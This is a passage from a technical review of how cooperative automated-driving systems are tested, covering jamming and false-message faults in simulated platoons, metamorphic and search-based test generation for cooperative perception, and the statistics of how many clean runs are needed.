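| Deceptive jamming | Interference power | All | 47% |
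| Destructive interference | Factor that reduces the signal's power | All | 27.5% |
| Destructive interference | The same factor | Last | 26% |
| Destructive interference | The same factor | Second | 7% |

The first two results are almost the same because a milliwatt of interference lowers the SINR as much as a milliwatt of noise. Despite its name, the "deceptive" model doesn't deliver false messages to any car. An earlier thesis, *A Simulation-based Methodology to Assess the Impact of Jamming Attacks* (Malik, 2024), distinguishes jamming, which stops packets from arriving, from attacks that put false information into valid packets. All five ComFASE models are jamming models.

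The last car is much more vulnerable than the second because it also needs messages from the leader, which is three times as far away, making the signal 9.5 dB weaker in free space. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues, whose study Malik cites, found that interference at the second car disturbed string stability most. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since one study measured collisions and the other measured how disturbances grow along the line.

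### Four controllers under the same faults

*A Security Benchmarking Approach for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Applications* (Malik, Sangchoolie and Karlsson, 2025) uses the noise model to compare four CACC controllers that come with Plexe. P1, described in the platoon section, needs messages from the leader and the car ahead. Flatbed also holds a fixed distance but brakes when cars come too close. Ploeg uses the acceleration of the car ahead and switches to ACC when the link fails. Consensus uses its own sensors and the positions and speeds of all the other cars.

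The platoon had four cars on an otherwise empty single-lane road, and the leader drove at up to 100 km/h. Each controller went through 3,575 runs, one for each combination of 13 start times, 11 durations and 25 noise values, for a total of 14,300 across all controllers.

| Controller | Target gap | Collisions | Braking above 5 m/s² without a collision | Severe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Fixed distance | 1,475 | 0 | 41.3% |
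| Flatbed | Fixed distance | 1,238 | 526 | 49.3% |
| Ploeg | Fixed time | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Consensus | Fixed time | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Malik and colleagues call P1 the most vulnerable, although Flatbed has more severe runs. The ranking depends on whether hard braking counts as a failure. A collision is clearly worse for the cars in the platoon, but hard braking can cause a collision with traffic behind them, and this simulation included no such traffic.

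The difference between the upper and lower halves of the table is too large to be explained by definitions, but the controllers did not have the same room to react. P1 and Flatbed kept vehicles 5 m apart. Ploeg and Consensus keep a gap that grows with speed, and at 100 km/h even a time gap of 0.5 s is 14 m. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a better control law from that of a longer gap. Running P1 at the distances that Ploeg and Consensus keep would separate the two.

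The noise values ran from 0.04 to 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ mW, or from −64 to −50 dBm. The free-space formula shows what this means for the cars. Assume that the leader transmits at 20 dBm and that the antennas of neighbouring cars are 9 m apart (a 5 m gap and a car 4 m long). The leader's signal then has the following SINR:

| Noise | At the second car | At the fourth car |
|---|---|---|
| −64 dBm | 17 dB | 7.5 dB |
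| −50 dBm | 3 dB | −6.5 dB |

The same noise can therefore leave the second car's link working while the fourth car receives nothing from the leader. A test that drops messages with equal probability for every car would not reproduce this.

P1 had 143 runs with no effect, exactly the number of runs at each noise value (13 × 11). They were spread evenly over start times and durations, so the weakest noise probably destroyed no messages. But Consensus had 3,551 benign runs (99.3%), so it braked harder than 1.53 m/s² in almost every run, apparently even with the weakest noise. Consensus may brake harder than that without any fault, and the study may have used one limit for all four controllers. Comparing each controller with its own fault-free (golden) run would avoid this problem.

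Each combination also ran only once. Veins uses a random number to decide whether a packet survives, so at medium noise a collision may be partly due to chance. Looking at neighbouring combinations together averages out some of this randomness, but a tester interested in one combination has to repeat it with other seeds.

### Two repairs to P1

Malik's team used the same grid to test the two fallbacks from the platoon section, the switch to ACC (P1B in the thesis) and the modified control law (P1A). P1A has one variant for a complete loss of communication and another for a partial loss. The reduction in collisions reported earlier comes from the partial-loss variant.

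A partial loss of messages can be harder to handle than a complete one. Ohlsson and Sharma (2024), in *Improving the resilience of a CACC controller against jamming attacks*, compared P1 with eight fallback variants. The best variant reduced collisions from 1,475 to 637. Almost all of the remaining collisions happened below the upper third of the noise range, where some messages probably still get through. Ohlsson and Sharma also tested every variant on only the 143 combinations with maximum noise. A tester who ran only those tests would have seen hardly any collisions with the best variant and might have approved it.

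Ohlsson and Sharma also measured how many messages were lost at each noise value. This makes results easier to reuse, because a loss rate can be compared with road measurements, while a noise power means little outside one radio model.

Counting only collisions favours fallbacks that trigger too easily. P1B reacts to a single missed message, so even the earlier example link with 10% loss would trigger it repeatedly. Testers should therefore include mild faults that need no reaction and count how often the controller switches to its fallback anyway.

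### Delaying packets between real programs

P1 in Plexe is a simulation model, so a fault-injection campaign with it can't find bugs in a product. To find those, the tester has to run the real software and inject the fault into the network that connects its parts. Malik did this with the control software of a remotely driven vehicle from the company Roboauto, simulating the vehicle and the Wi-Fi network. For safety, the software brakes when the communication delay exceeds 150 ms, and it stops the vehicle and disconnects when nothing arrives for 1,500 ms.

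Of 1,680 runs with delays, about 45% ended in a disconnection and 31% in safe braking. Another 7% showed small changes in speed, and 16% had no noticeable effect. Delays below 150 ms had no effect, those between 350 and 1,500 ms usually triggered braking, and longer ones led to disconnection. In another 23 runs with a total outage, the vehicle always disconnected within about three seconds.

The written rules make these results easier to judge than those of the platoon campaigns, because a tester can check each run against what the software is supposed to do rather than only against the golden run. Some of the safety reactions came slightly too early or too late, but the software may not be at fault. It ran in real time while the network simulator ran much faster, so Malik's team had to work out a conversion between the two clocks. An error in that conversion could also explain small differences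 in timing.

NetLoiter, a tool by Rozsíval and Smrčka that Malik discusses, changes the packets that pass between real programs, typically over a wired connection, instead of using a network simulator. This removes the mismatch between clocks, but because there is no radio, losses don't depend on where the vehicles are unless the tester supplies those positions from another source. A carmaker could use this method to check timeouts and message order, and a tool like ComFASE to study how losses and driving affect each other.

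### Messages that arrive on time but are wrong

In *ComFASE*, Malik and colleagues summarise earlier work with false messages in simulated platoons. Boeira and colleagues studied senders that pretend to be several vehicles, and Iorio and colleagues falsified positions, speeds and accelerations, then measured the distances between the cars. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) describes tests of three Plexe controllers with lost messages and false content. For lost messages, the researchers dropped everything the receiver got after the start time. One of their three models of false content added a position error that grew steadily, as it might with a drifting satellite receiver. They found that each controller could be attacked effectively by jamming or false data.

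The equation for P1 shows how small such an error can be. With its default settings, the controller gives a weight of 0.5 each to the radioed accelerations of the leader and of the car ahead. The second car is directly behind the leader, so the leader's reported acceleration gets both weights, a total of 1. Suppose the leader drives at constant speed but reports an acceleration of 0.4 m/s². The second car speeds up until the controller's other terms cancel the false value. Once the speeds match again, only the spacing term is left to do this. It offsets 0.04 m/s² for each metre that the car is too close, so the car would settle 10 m too close. The gap is only 5 m, so the car hits the leader, after about eight seconds if its engine responds at once.

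Any constant acceleration error above 0.2 m/s² eventually closes the gap. An accelerometer reads 0.2 m/s² at constant speed on a 2% uphill slope, unless the software corrects for the gradient. Every message still arrives on time and in the right format, so a fallback triggered by missing messages doesn't start.

False content could also change the ranking of the controllers. P1 measures the distance to the car ahead by radar, so a false position in a message doesn't affect its spacing. Consensus, which performed best when messages were lost, uses the positions that all the other cars send. It can compare them with each other and with its own sensor readings, but only a test with false positions can show how well this works.

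A grid of preset errors shows how often a controller fails on the chosen values, but it may miss a small error that does harm only after some time. *A CAD Framework for Simulation of Network Level Attack on Platoons* (2022) presents a toolchain that searches for harmful errors instead. The tester describes the vehicles, the platoon and the safety limits, and the tool looks for false data that would break a limit, then simulates the effect of any it finds. The search can find failures that nobody thought to include in a grid, but it depends on its model of the vehicles.

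### Video links in a radio chamber

One set of tests in Malik's thesis uses a real radio signal. These tests concern a drone that films the road ahead and sends live video over Wi-Fi to an automated shuttle that carries logs out of a forest. The video covers areas the shuttle's own sensors can't see, so it serves the same purpose as the roadside camera opposite the van. The tests took place in an anechoic chamber, a shielded room whose walls absorb radio waves, so the interference can't disturb other users and conditions stay the same from run to run.

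The team compared two protocols for sending the video under broadband noise: UDP, which sends each packet once without checking whether it arrives, and SRT (Secure Reliable Transport), which resends lost packets and supports encryption. They then compared the received images with the originals and classed them as perfect, degraded or lost. They looked at partial damage because a degraded image can cause detection errors.

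UDP kept better image quality overall and permanently lost fewer frames. SRT delivered more perfect frames but was more sensitive to the noise, particularly with encryption. Resending packets therefore doesn't always make a link more robust. It helps when a few packets go missing, but the resent packets must cross the same disturbed channel, which may partly explain the result.

The team did not run an object detector on the damaged images, so the tests don't show at what point the shuttle would overlook a person. Malik also notes that the interference strength applies only to this arrangement of devices. The chamber lacks the reflections from buildings and parked cars that caused many of the errors on the street near Munich described earlier. The tests used Wi-Fi video instead of 802.11p status messages, so they don't confirm the platoon simulations. Malik leaves a comparison of the simulated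 noise model with a real disturbance to future work.

### One road and one radio model

All the ComFASE platoon campaigns used four identical cars, free-space radio and a road without other traffic. The simulated radio had no security functions. Malik treats the results as qualitative, not as exact limits for real roads.

Other researchers have varied some of these conditions. *Evaluating the impact of adversarial traffic patterns on vanet communication* (2026) uses Veins with a street map of Erlangen, Germany, three traffic densities and a roadside unit, and measures how well messages get through. *Evaluation of Jamming Attacks on NR-V2X Systems* (2025) covers 5G-V2X in simulation and experiments. Neither study matches the conditions of the platoon campaigns, so it is still unknown how many of P1's collisions would occur with other traffic on the channel or with another radio. A tester could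 find out by repeating a sample of the 3,575 runs under each new condition, including runs that were harmless the first time.

### Taking fault values from measurements

Malik and colleagues chose their values to cover the range from weak to total disturbance. They stopped at a noise power above which the results no longer changed. This is a sensible way to find where a controller fails, but it does not measure how often a car would meet such a fault. Of the 15 delays in the first campaign, 12 are longer than 694 ms, the slowest round trip in the mobile-network measurements at Tongji University. Direct radio is usually faster than a mobile network.

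To simulate lost messages, a tester can start with a recording of which messages arrived on a real road. Fitting the simple two-state model takes only the share of messages lost, p, and the average length of a run of losses, L. After each message, the chance of leaving the bad state is 1/L, and the chance of entering it is p / (L(1 − p)). For the earlier example, with 10% loss in runs of five on average, these are 0.2 and 0.022. The simulator can then generate outages of realistic length and frequency.

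The model also shows how realistic a fixed grid is. At ten messages a second, the example channel has 720 outages an hour, distributed as follows:

| Messages lost in a row | Length of outage | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | About 1 s | 97 times an hour |
| 20 or more | About 2 s | 10 times an hour |
| 40 or more | About 4 s | Once in 8 hours |
| 50 or more | About 5 s | Once in 78 hours |

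On such a channel, most of the durations in the delay campaign would almost never occur by chance. Deliberate interference can cause much longer outages, which measurements of normal traffic do not cover. Testers should therefore run the two cases separately and not add up their results.

A campaign can give a rough estimate of risk if the frequencies of outages and manoeuvres have been measured. Suppose that outages of 2 s or more lead to a collision for half of all start times, that the platoon drives in such a wave 1% of the time, and that there are 10 such outages an hour. This gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 collisions an hour, or one in 20 hours. The estimate assumes that outages and manoeuvres are independent, which is doubtful at a junction, where a lorry can block the link and make the cars brake at the same moment.

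This method is least reliable for rare outages. An hour of recording on the example channel would most likely contain no outage of 4 s, so testers have to rely on the model for the frequency of long outages. Real channels may produce more of them than the model predicts, for instance in a tunnel or behind a row of lorries. Testers can record in such places separately and keep some longer outages in the grid, marked as assumed.

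Errors in message content can be measured in a similar way. A test vehicle with an accurate reference position can record the errors in what other vehicles report and how long each error lasts. The tester can then inject continuous stretches of these recorded errors into the messages. Drawing a new random error for each message would not reproduce how long errors last, so the test would miss faults like the steady 0.2 m/s² error that makes P1 hit the car ahead.

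## Generating test cases and judging the results

Recordings from real roads give a tester realistic fault values, but the tester still has to choose which faults to combine with which traffic scenes. The van scene alone has more than a million cases with three cooperating agents, and most of them are harmless. The tester also needs a way to decide which outcomes count as failures. For detection, this usually means drawing a box by hand around every object in every agent's view. V2V4Real, the set of recordings from two real cars, has 240,000 such boxes for 20,000 lidar frames, and every new recording needs its own. Both problems came up in the survey by Liao and colleagues, whose respondents said they still needed more varied rare cases and more complete test criteria.

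### Metamorphic testing with CooTest

Metamorphic testing replaces hand-drawn labels with an expected relation between two outputs. For example, delaying one car's data by 100 ms in a recorded scene doesn't change which vehicles are on the road, so the system should still report the same ones. If it doesn't, the tester has found a possible fault without labelling anything.

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *CooTest*, applied this idea to cooperative perception. Their relation is

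CP(γ(S)) ≈ CP(S)

where S is a recorded scene, γ is an operator that alters it, and CP is the list of boxes that the cooperative system reports. Exact equality would flag a box that moves by a centimetre, so they compare average precision (AP) instead. The tool has seven operators, and for each test it draws a random strength from a fixed range. The last column gives the fall in AP across six fusion systems on V2V4Real.

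| Operator | What it changes | Range | Fall in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Age of the sender's data | 0 to 300 ms | 8.3% |
| Misalignment | Sender's position and heading | ±0.2 m, ±2° | 1.8% |
| Global loss | Shared feature values picked at random, replaced by noise | 0 to 100% | 20.3% |
| Channel loss | Whole channels of the shared features, replaced by noise | 0 to 100% | 16% |
| Rain | Lidar points of all vehicles | 0.1 to 10 mm/h | 20.6% |
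| Snow | Lidar points of all vehicles | 0.1 to 2.4 mm/h | 21.7% |
| Fog | Lidar points of all vehicles | Visibility of 200 to 1,000 m | 22.3% |

The figures depend on the ranges, so they don't show that fog is more dangerous than delay. Rain, snow and fog also degrade the ego vehicle's own lidar, so a car without V2X would lose accuracy too. The two loss operators put noise where a real receiver would have a gap, so a system that recognises gaps might do better on the road than in this test.

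Misalignment has a small effect partly because the position error is at most 0.2 m, a third of the largest error in the pose tests described earlier, though the heading range is wider, up to 2°. The V2V4Real recordings already contain positioning errors, which may have lowered the starting score and hidden some of the effect.

Late fusion was the most robust to the disturbances. Across all operators, its AP fell from 55.1 to 48.7, while F-Cooper's fell from 60.7 to 45.4.

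### Choosing which altered scenes to keep

Seven operators with random strengths can produce any number of tests, so CooTest ranks them. It looks for objects that the ego vehicle detects alone but the fused result misses, which are the lost objects and spoiled positions among the six error patterns described earlier. The ranking score is

score = − Σ (s_i × o_i) / (n_E × n_CP)

The sum covers the n_E boxes that the ego vehicle detects on its own. For box i, s_i is the vehicle's confidence and o_i is the share of the box's volume covered by the n_CP boxes in the fused result. Guo, Xiao and colleagues then normalise the score, and a higher value means a more suspicious scene. The formula needs no labels because it uses the ego vehicle's confident detections in place of ground truth.

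Suppose the ego vehicle detects four cars, each with a confidence of 0.9, and the fused result contains eight boxes that fully cover all four. The score is −3.6 / 32 = −0.11. If the fused result misses two of the cars and contains only six boxes, the score rises to −1.8 / 24 = −0.075, so the scene with the errors ranks higher, as intended.

But dividing by n_CP also favours scenes with many fused boxes. If the fused result covers all four cars and reports 16 more objects, the score is −3.6 / 80 = −0.045, the highest of the three scenes, although the system lost none of the cars. The extra boxes may be real vehicles that only the sender sees, or phantoms.

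To test the ranking, the researchers kept 10% of the altered scenes, chosen either by score or at random. For all six systems, the sets chosen by score contained more misleading errors. The increase ranged from 33% for V2VNet (587 errors against 443) to 165% for late fusion (1,202 against 454). V2VNet's AP was 15.9 on the set chosen by score and 53.1 on the random set. A 33% increase in lost objects seems too small to explain that difference. Phantom boxes could explain it, since long lists tend to score higher, but the researchers didn't count them.

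CooTest runs the system under test on every altered scene before it can calculate a score, so ranking the scenes doesn't save computing time on that system. The ranking does leave engineers with fewer scenes to inspect or use for training.

Retraining on the selected scenes for five epochs (passes through the data) raised the average AP on altered scenes by 6.7 points. Misleading errors fell by 26% for late fusion to 76% for F-Cooper. On the original recordings, the average AP rose by 3.1%, although F-Cooper got slightly worse. The altered test scenes came from different recordings but used the same seven operators, so the result shows that a system can learn to resist disturbances it has trained on but doesn't show whether it would resist others.

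### When the output should change

CooTest's relation is reasonable for a short delay or a little noise. At the top of the loss range, however, noise replaces every value that the sender shared. If only the sender could see the pedestrian behind the van, a system working from that frame alone would have no evidence of the pedestrian. It should leave them out of the fused result, but the relation would count this as a fault.

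It would also give a perfect score to a system that ignores all received data, because that system's output never changes when communication gets worse.

A relation with an upper and a lower limit avoids the first problem:

E(S) ∩ CP(S) ⊆ CP(γ(S)) ⊆ E(S) ∪ CP(S)

E(S) is the list of objects that the ego vehicle reports on its own. When communication gets worse, the vehicle must still report every object that is in both E(S) and the list it reports with good communication. Every object it reports must also be in at least one of those two lists.

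Suppose a vehicle reports cars A and B on its own, and good cooperation adds pedestrian P. Under heavy message loss, the lists {A, B} and {A, B, P} pass. The list {A, P} fails because car B is missing, and {A, B, X} fails because X is in neither original list. The check needs no labels, but it works only for communication faults, since fog would also change the vehicle's own list. A system that ignores its messages would pass, so the tester also needs to check that good messages add objects the vehicle can't detect alone.

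### Moving objects in every agent's view

CooTest changes the data but not the traffic, so it can't create a new hidden car. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents V2XGen, a tool that can. It edits real lidar recordings by inserting, deleting, resizing, rotating or moving vehicles.

The edit has to match in all views. A car inserted 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle may be 15 m to the left of the sender, which sees its side instead of its rear. To insert a car, V2XGen works as follows:

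1. It finds the road surface in each agent's lidar data and picks a spot that lies on the road in every view and overlaps no other object.
2. It checks that at least one cooperating vehicle has less than 90% of the new car hidden from it.
3. It simulates each agent's lidar beams and calculates where they would hit a 3D model of the car. The models come from a library of 3,483 cars.
4. In each view, it removes the old points behind the new car, and the parts of the new car that lie behind older objects.

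Deleting a car leaves a gap where it blocked the beams, so the tool rebuilds the road surface and any vehicles that were behind the car. The other three operators delete a vehicle and reinsert it resized by up to 10%, turned by 5 to 30 degrees or moved elsewhere on the road.

V2XGen also uses metamorphic relations. The system should report the same objects as before, plus the new car after an insertion or minus the deleted object after a deletion. These relations suit cooperative systems better than requiring unchanged output, because the tester knows exactly what changed in the scene. A correct system can still violate them if the inserted car hides another one from every agent.

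The tool discards an edit if no single agent can detect the changed vehicle. This removes unrealistic objects but also an important test of early fusion, which should detect some objects that no single agent can.

V2XGen's designers compared its edited scenes with those from simpler methods that edit each agent's data separately. They measured how much the statistics of the edited lidar data differed from those of real data, so lower scores are better. After one edit per scene, V2XGen scored 186.6 on V2V4Real and the simpler methods 199.5. On V2X-Real, a second set of real recordings from city streets, V2XGen scored 24.7 and the simpler methods 52.5. Both sets of scores got worse with each additional edit, up to the three tested. In a questionnaire, most of the 22 participants also found V2XGen's scenes more natural.

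### What V2XGen finds

V2XGen counts two kinds of error. An occlusion error is a missed object that is at least partly hidden from the ego vehicle, and a long-range error is a missed object more than 50 m away. An object is missed if no reported box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5.

To rank scenes, the tool adds up a score for every missed object. For occlusion errors, the score is

hidden share for the ego vehicle × (1 − hidden share) for each sender

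If a missed car is 80% hidden from the ego vehicle and 10% hidden from the sender, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Adding a second sender that can't see the car at all reduces the score to zero. The tool's designers intended this, since a blocked sender can't help. But at a junction, one sender often sees a car well while another can't see it, and fusion could then wrongly override the sender with the clear view. Testers with more than one sender could use the visibility from the sender with the best view instead of multiplying across all senders.

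For the main comparison, the researchers applied three selection rules to a pool of generated scenes and kept 15%. The table gives the occlusion errors on V2V4Real, with the error rate in brackets.

| System | V2XGen's score | CooTest's score | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 1,887 (37%) | 626 (27%) | 653 (27%) |
| Late fusion | 1,562 (31%) | 386 (17%) | 379 (16%) |
| V2X-ViT | 1,927 (37%) | 530 (23%) | 520 (22%) |
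| F-Cooper | 2,012 (45%) | 620 (27%) | 637 (27%) |

The error counts exaggerate the difference, because V2XGen's rule also picks scenes with more hidden objects. For late fusion it found four times as many errors as CooTest's rule, but the error rate was less than twice as high. The comparison's design also favours V2XGen, whose score adds up the missed objects that the comparison counts. CooTest's score is meant to find objects that the ego vehicle can detect alone, so its rule could still suit its own purpose even though it did no better than chance here.

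Retraining gives a more independent check, because the researchers could test the retrained systems on unedited recordings. On V2V4Real, the average AP of the six systems rose by 8.5 points after training on scenes chosen by V2XGen's score, compared with 6.1 points for randomly chosen scenes and 5.1 for CooTest's selection. Random selection therefore produced more than two thirds of the gain achieved with V2XGen's score. Neither study reports a control trained for the same number of extra epochs on unedited recordings, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

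Both tools work on recorded data and, as their designers acknowledge, don't show how a detection error affects driving. Their experiments cover only vehicles because V2V4Real has no labelled pedestrians.

### Constrained sampling with VAST

A closed-loop test can show whether the car crashes, but each run takes minutes and most random scenes are uneventful. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) reduces the time spent on uneventful runs by restricting where and when other vehicles appear. Its toolchain uses Scenic, a language for describing scenes with probability distributions and constraints. For example, a tester can require another car to be inside the junction, and to be within 15 m of the ego vehicle in at least 80% of samples. AWSIM then runs the scene while Autoware controls the ego vehicle.

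They counted a run as an edge case if either of two measures fell below a threshold. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction:

TTC = distance / closing speed

A car 30 m away that closes in at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 3 s, which is the threshold. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it, and its threshold is 2 s. Researchers call these surrogate safety measures because they are used in place of collisions, which are rarer.

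In the unconstrained runs, another vehicle could start anywhere on the approach lane and moved off after a random wait. In the constrained runs, it started in a band near the junction and moved off when the ego vehicle approached.

| 25 runs each | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | 10 (40%) | 20 (80%) |
| Average time per edge case found | 259.7 s | 110.4 s |
| Average speed of the other vehicle | 7.5 m/s | 11.5 m/s |
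| Only PET below its threshold | 4 | 20 |
| Only TTC below its threshold | 4 | 0 |
| Both below | 2 | 0 |

The constraints doubled the yield of edge cases, but all 20 were of one kind. A tester who used only the constrained version would have missed the cases with a short time to collision. The 80% figure depends on the sampler and does not indicate how often such encounters happen on real roads.

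A second experiment tested the benefit of V2X. Another vehicle ran a red light from a direction the ego vehicle couldn't see. The ego vehicle drove either with only its own sensors or with object data from a Dynamic Map, a shared map that collects what roadside sensors detect and sends it to vehicles. Autoware doesn't behave identically on every run, so Ito and Azumi ran each version 50 times.

The ego vehicle had a collision in 39 runs (78%) without the map data and in 20 (40%) with them. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 56, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But of the 30 runs with map data and no collision, 28 still had a time to collision below 3 s, and in two runs the car didn't reach its goal in time. In several of the 20 collisions with map data, the car slowed for a distant vehicle on the map, and a nearer vehicle that didn't give way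 then hit the car.

The map data came straight from the simulator's record of where everything was, with no delay, packet loss or sensor error. The experiment therefore measures the most that the data could help this software in this scene. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, which estimates the benefit from recorded traffic, also treats all communication as instantaneous. Ito and Azumi plan to add delay, loss and outdated data. Running the same 50 scenes at several levels of each would show how quickly the gain disappears.

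### Searching for failures

Constrained sampling draws each scene independently, whereas a search uses the result of one run to choose the next. Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a common form of search that repeatedly changes the input and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes two fuzzing tools for single vehicles. AV-Fuzzer changes simulated traffic to provoke violations, and DriveFuzz also uses measures of driving quality to guide the search.

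*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses search to test six V2X functions that rely on messages, such as warnings about red lights, crossing vehicles and hard braking ahead. A large language model turns a written description of a test into a scene, which then runs in CARLA with faults in the messages.

Before a run, the tool checks whether the fault can affect the result. The warning for crossing vehicles accepts data up to 0.5 s old. At ten messages a second and 10 ms latency, losing four messages in a row raises the age to at least 0.41 s, which the function may still accept. Losing five raises it to at least 0.51 s, so the tool suggests dropping five. In tests of this warning, the check nearly doubled the average number of failures found with the same budget, from 15.3 to 29.

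The search then measures how close a harmless run came to failing. For functions that monitor other vehicles, this margin is the smallest distance to another vehicle. For traffic-light functions, it is the time between when the car last had the wrong state for the light and its next decision. If the car registered a red light as green until 0.2 s before it decided to stop, a slightly later fault would have been dangerous. The search gives each scene a weight of 1 / (0.5 + margin), so a scene with a margin of 0.5 is 20 times as likely to produce the next variant as one with a margin of 19.5.

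Of 50 scenes with faults, only seven produced a failure at first. Most lost or delayed messages did no harm because the functions detected that their data were old. Wrong data that appeared current were more dangerous. The search found failures in 23 of the other 43 scenes, after a median of eight runs. The language model also rewrote the descriptions of unsuccessful tests, which produced failures in eight scenes, including two where the search could not produce one. In one test, a faulty message kept showing the same traffic-light phase, but the fault began only after the car had decided to stop. The rewritten test extended the fault to cover the decision, and the car ran the red light.

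The total number of scenes rose from seven to 32. After finding a failure, the tool weakens or removes faults one at a time for as long as the failure persists. This reduced every failure to a single fault, which makes the cause much easier to trace.

The search ran in a simplified simulator, not in CARLA, and the six functions follow simple fixed rules. The 32 failures therefore show that the search works on this model, but a carmaker would have to repeat the search with its own software.

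### Comparing the rules for failure

Wu and colleagues also use a stricter rule for attributing a failure to the messages. In each run, an invisible copy of the car drives the same route with the same software but receives perfect information. The tool counts a communication failure only if the real car fails and its copy doesn't. If both crash, it attributes the crash to the traffic situation.

In 60 of 112 scenes in CARLA, the car made at least one decision based on wrong information, but only one of these scenes was a failure caused by communication. Without this rule, a test that raised an alarm whenever the car had wrong information would have been wrong in 59 of those 60 scenes. The comparison is weaker in long runs because other drivers react only to the real car, even after its copy has moved away from it.

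| Test oracle | A run fails if | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal output | Detections change when communication gets worse | Penalises correct changes; passes a system that ignores its messages |
| No worse than alone | The car does worse with messages than without | Also passes a system that ignores its messages |
| Compared with perfect information | The car fails, but its copy with true data doesn't | Leaves out scenes in which both crash |
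| Time to collision | The value falls below a threshold | Depends on the threshold, and misses short gaps at equal speed |
| Collision | The car hits something | Misses near misses and cars that never move |

Surrogate measures give information in every run, but they can mislead. Two platoon vehicles 5 m apart at the same speed have an infinite TTC because the gap isn't closing, but they can collide if the rear one brakes 0.2 s late. A car creeping up to a queue at 1 m/s has a TTC of only 2.5 s at a distance of 2.5 m, although the situation is harmless. In Ito and Azumi's second experiment, 20 of the 50 runs with map data ended in a collision, but PET fell below 2 s in only one of the 47 runs where they could measure it. At least 16 collisions therefore happened in runs with a seemingly safe PET, possibly because the value was for a different crossing vehicle.

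A collision is the clearest failure, but a test that checks only for collisions will pass cars that don't move. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a safety system that overrides the plans of several automated vehicles when they conflict. When the system ran without its deadlock check, the vehicles still avoided collisions but blocked each other more often than with no safety system. A test should therefore also set a time limit for reaching the goal.

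Detection scores need a similar refinement. AP at a fixed IoU threshold treats a box 0.5 m too far away and one 0.5 m too near as equally good, but the car would brake too late if the box were too far away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a score that penalises a box more if it is further from the ego vehicle than the real object. Most detectors lost points on this score. Cooperative detectors lost more than vehicle-only ones but still scored higher.

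A tester who scores hidden objects separately can measure only recall. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* explains that a false detection matches no real object, so it can't be classed as hidden or visible. A system could therefore raise its recall on hidden objects by reporting false detections in every blind spot. To catch this, the tester should count needless braking in closed-loop runs.

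A tester can combine the rules by first applying equal output and its two-sided version, which take little enough computing to run on thousands of recorded scenes. The tester can then run the suspicious scenes in closed loop, with and without messages, and judge the results by collisions, smallest gaps and missed goals.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all runs. The probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n clean runs, set this probability to 5%:

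(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gave 299 runs for a fault that appears once in 100.

Wu and colleagues ran 100 normal, fault-free scenes and found no false alarms, but the false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. This upper limit is 3/n for n runs without a failure, and it rises to about 4.7/n if one failure occurs. If engineers then change the software, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

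To show that a system fails in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, a tester needs 300,000 runs without a failure. A run with one other vehicle takes 111 s on average in Ito and Azumi's toolchain, so 300,000 runs would take more than a year on one computer. Their simulation ran at 0.38 times real speed with one other vehicle and 0.2 times with 16, and restarting the software between runs added more time.

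The limit applies only to the kind of runs that the tester drew. If a sampler places every vehicle near the junction, 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate at no more than 1% for vehicles that start there. If one vehicle in 50 starts there in normal traffic, failures among those vehicles affect at most 0.02% of all encounters. The runs contain no information about the other 49 vehicles. A tester can't estimate a failure rate from scenes found by a search, because the search picks them for being close to failure.

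The runs also have to be independent, which is a problem when testers repeat scenes. Suppose 5% of all scenes always end in a collision. With 300 different scenes, the tester is almost certain to include at least one that ends in a collision. With 30 scenes repeated ten times each, the number of runs is the same, but the chance of including none is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. New scenes are therefore more useful than repeats for estimating an overall failure rate.

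Testers need to run each scene several times to judge it, because radio messages are lost at random. Wu and colleagues simulated three cars in a row, in which the third could learn that the first had braked hard only if the second relayed the warning. Without the relay, the third car crashed in seven of ten runs that differed only in their random numbers. A single run would have had a 30% chance of showing no crash. Even ten runs without a failure are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in that scene.

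Randomness also distorts comparisons between two runs, which metamorphic testing and the "no worse than alone" rule depend on. Suppose a scene ends in a collision 30% of the time, whether or not the tester applies a change. A single pair of runs, one with the change and one without, will then have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and in half of those cases the change will seem to have caused the collision. Using the same random seed for both runs doesn't reliably prevent this, so the tester should run each version repeatedly and compare their failure rates.

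A sensible way to divide the budget is to run many different scenes once, then repeat those with a failure or a small gap. Repeating a random sample of the rest would show how many dangerous scenes passed by luck.

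## Tests with real radios, vehicles and roads

A simulator can run thousands of scenes, but its errors affect every run. Simulations often leave out constant sensor errors, irregular communication delays and details of how vehicles brake and steer, according to *From Optimizable to Interactable* (2026), which proposes tests that mix real and virtual vehicles. Testers therefore replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

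| Step | What becomes real | What stays simulated or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Radio bench | The radios and their software | The street, the traffic and the car |
| Vehicle in the loop | The car, with its brakes, tyres and computers | Other road users, and often the car's sensor data and radio link |
| Proving ground | Several cars, their sensors and the radio channel | Other road users, who follow a script |
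| Public road | Everything | Nothing, but the tester can't choose what happens |

### Radios on a bench

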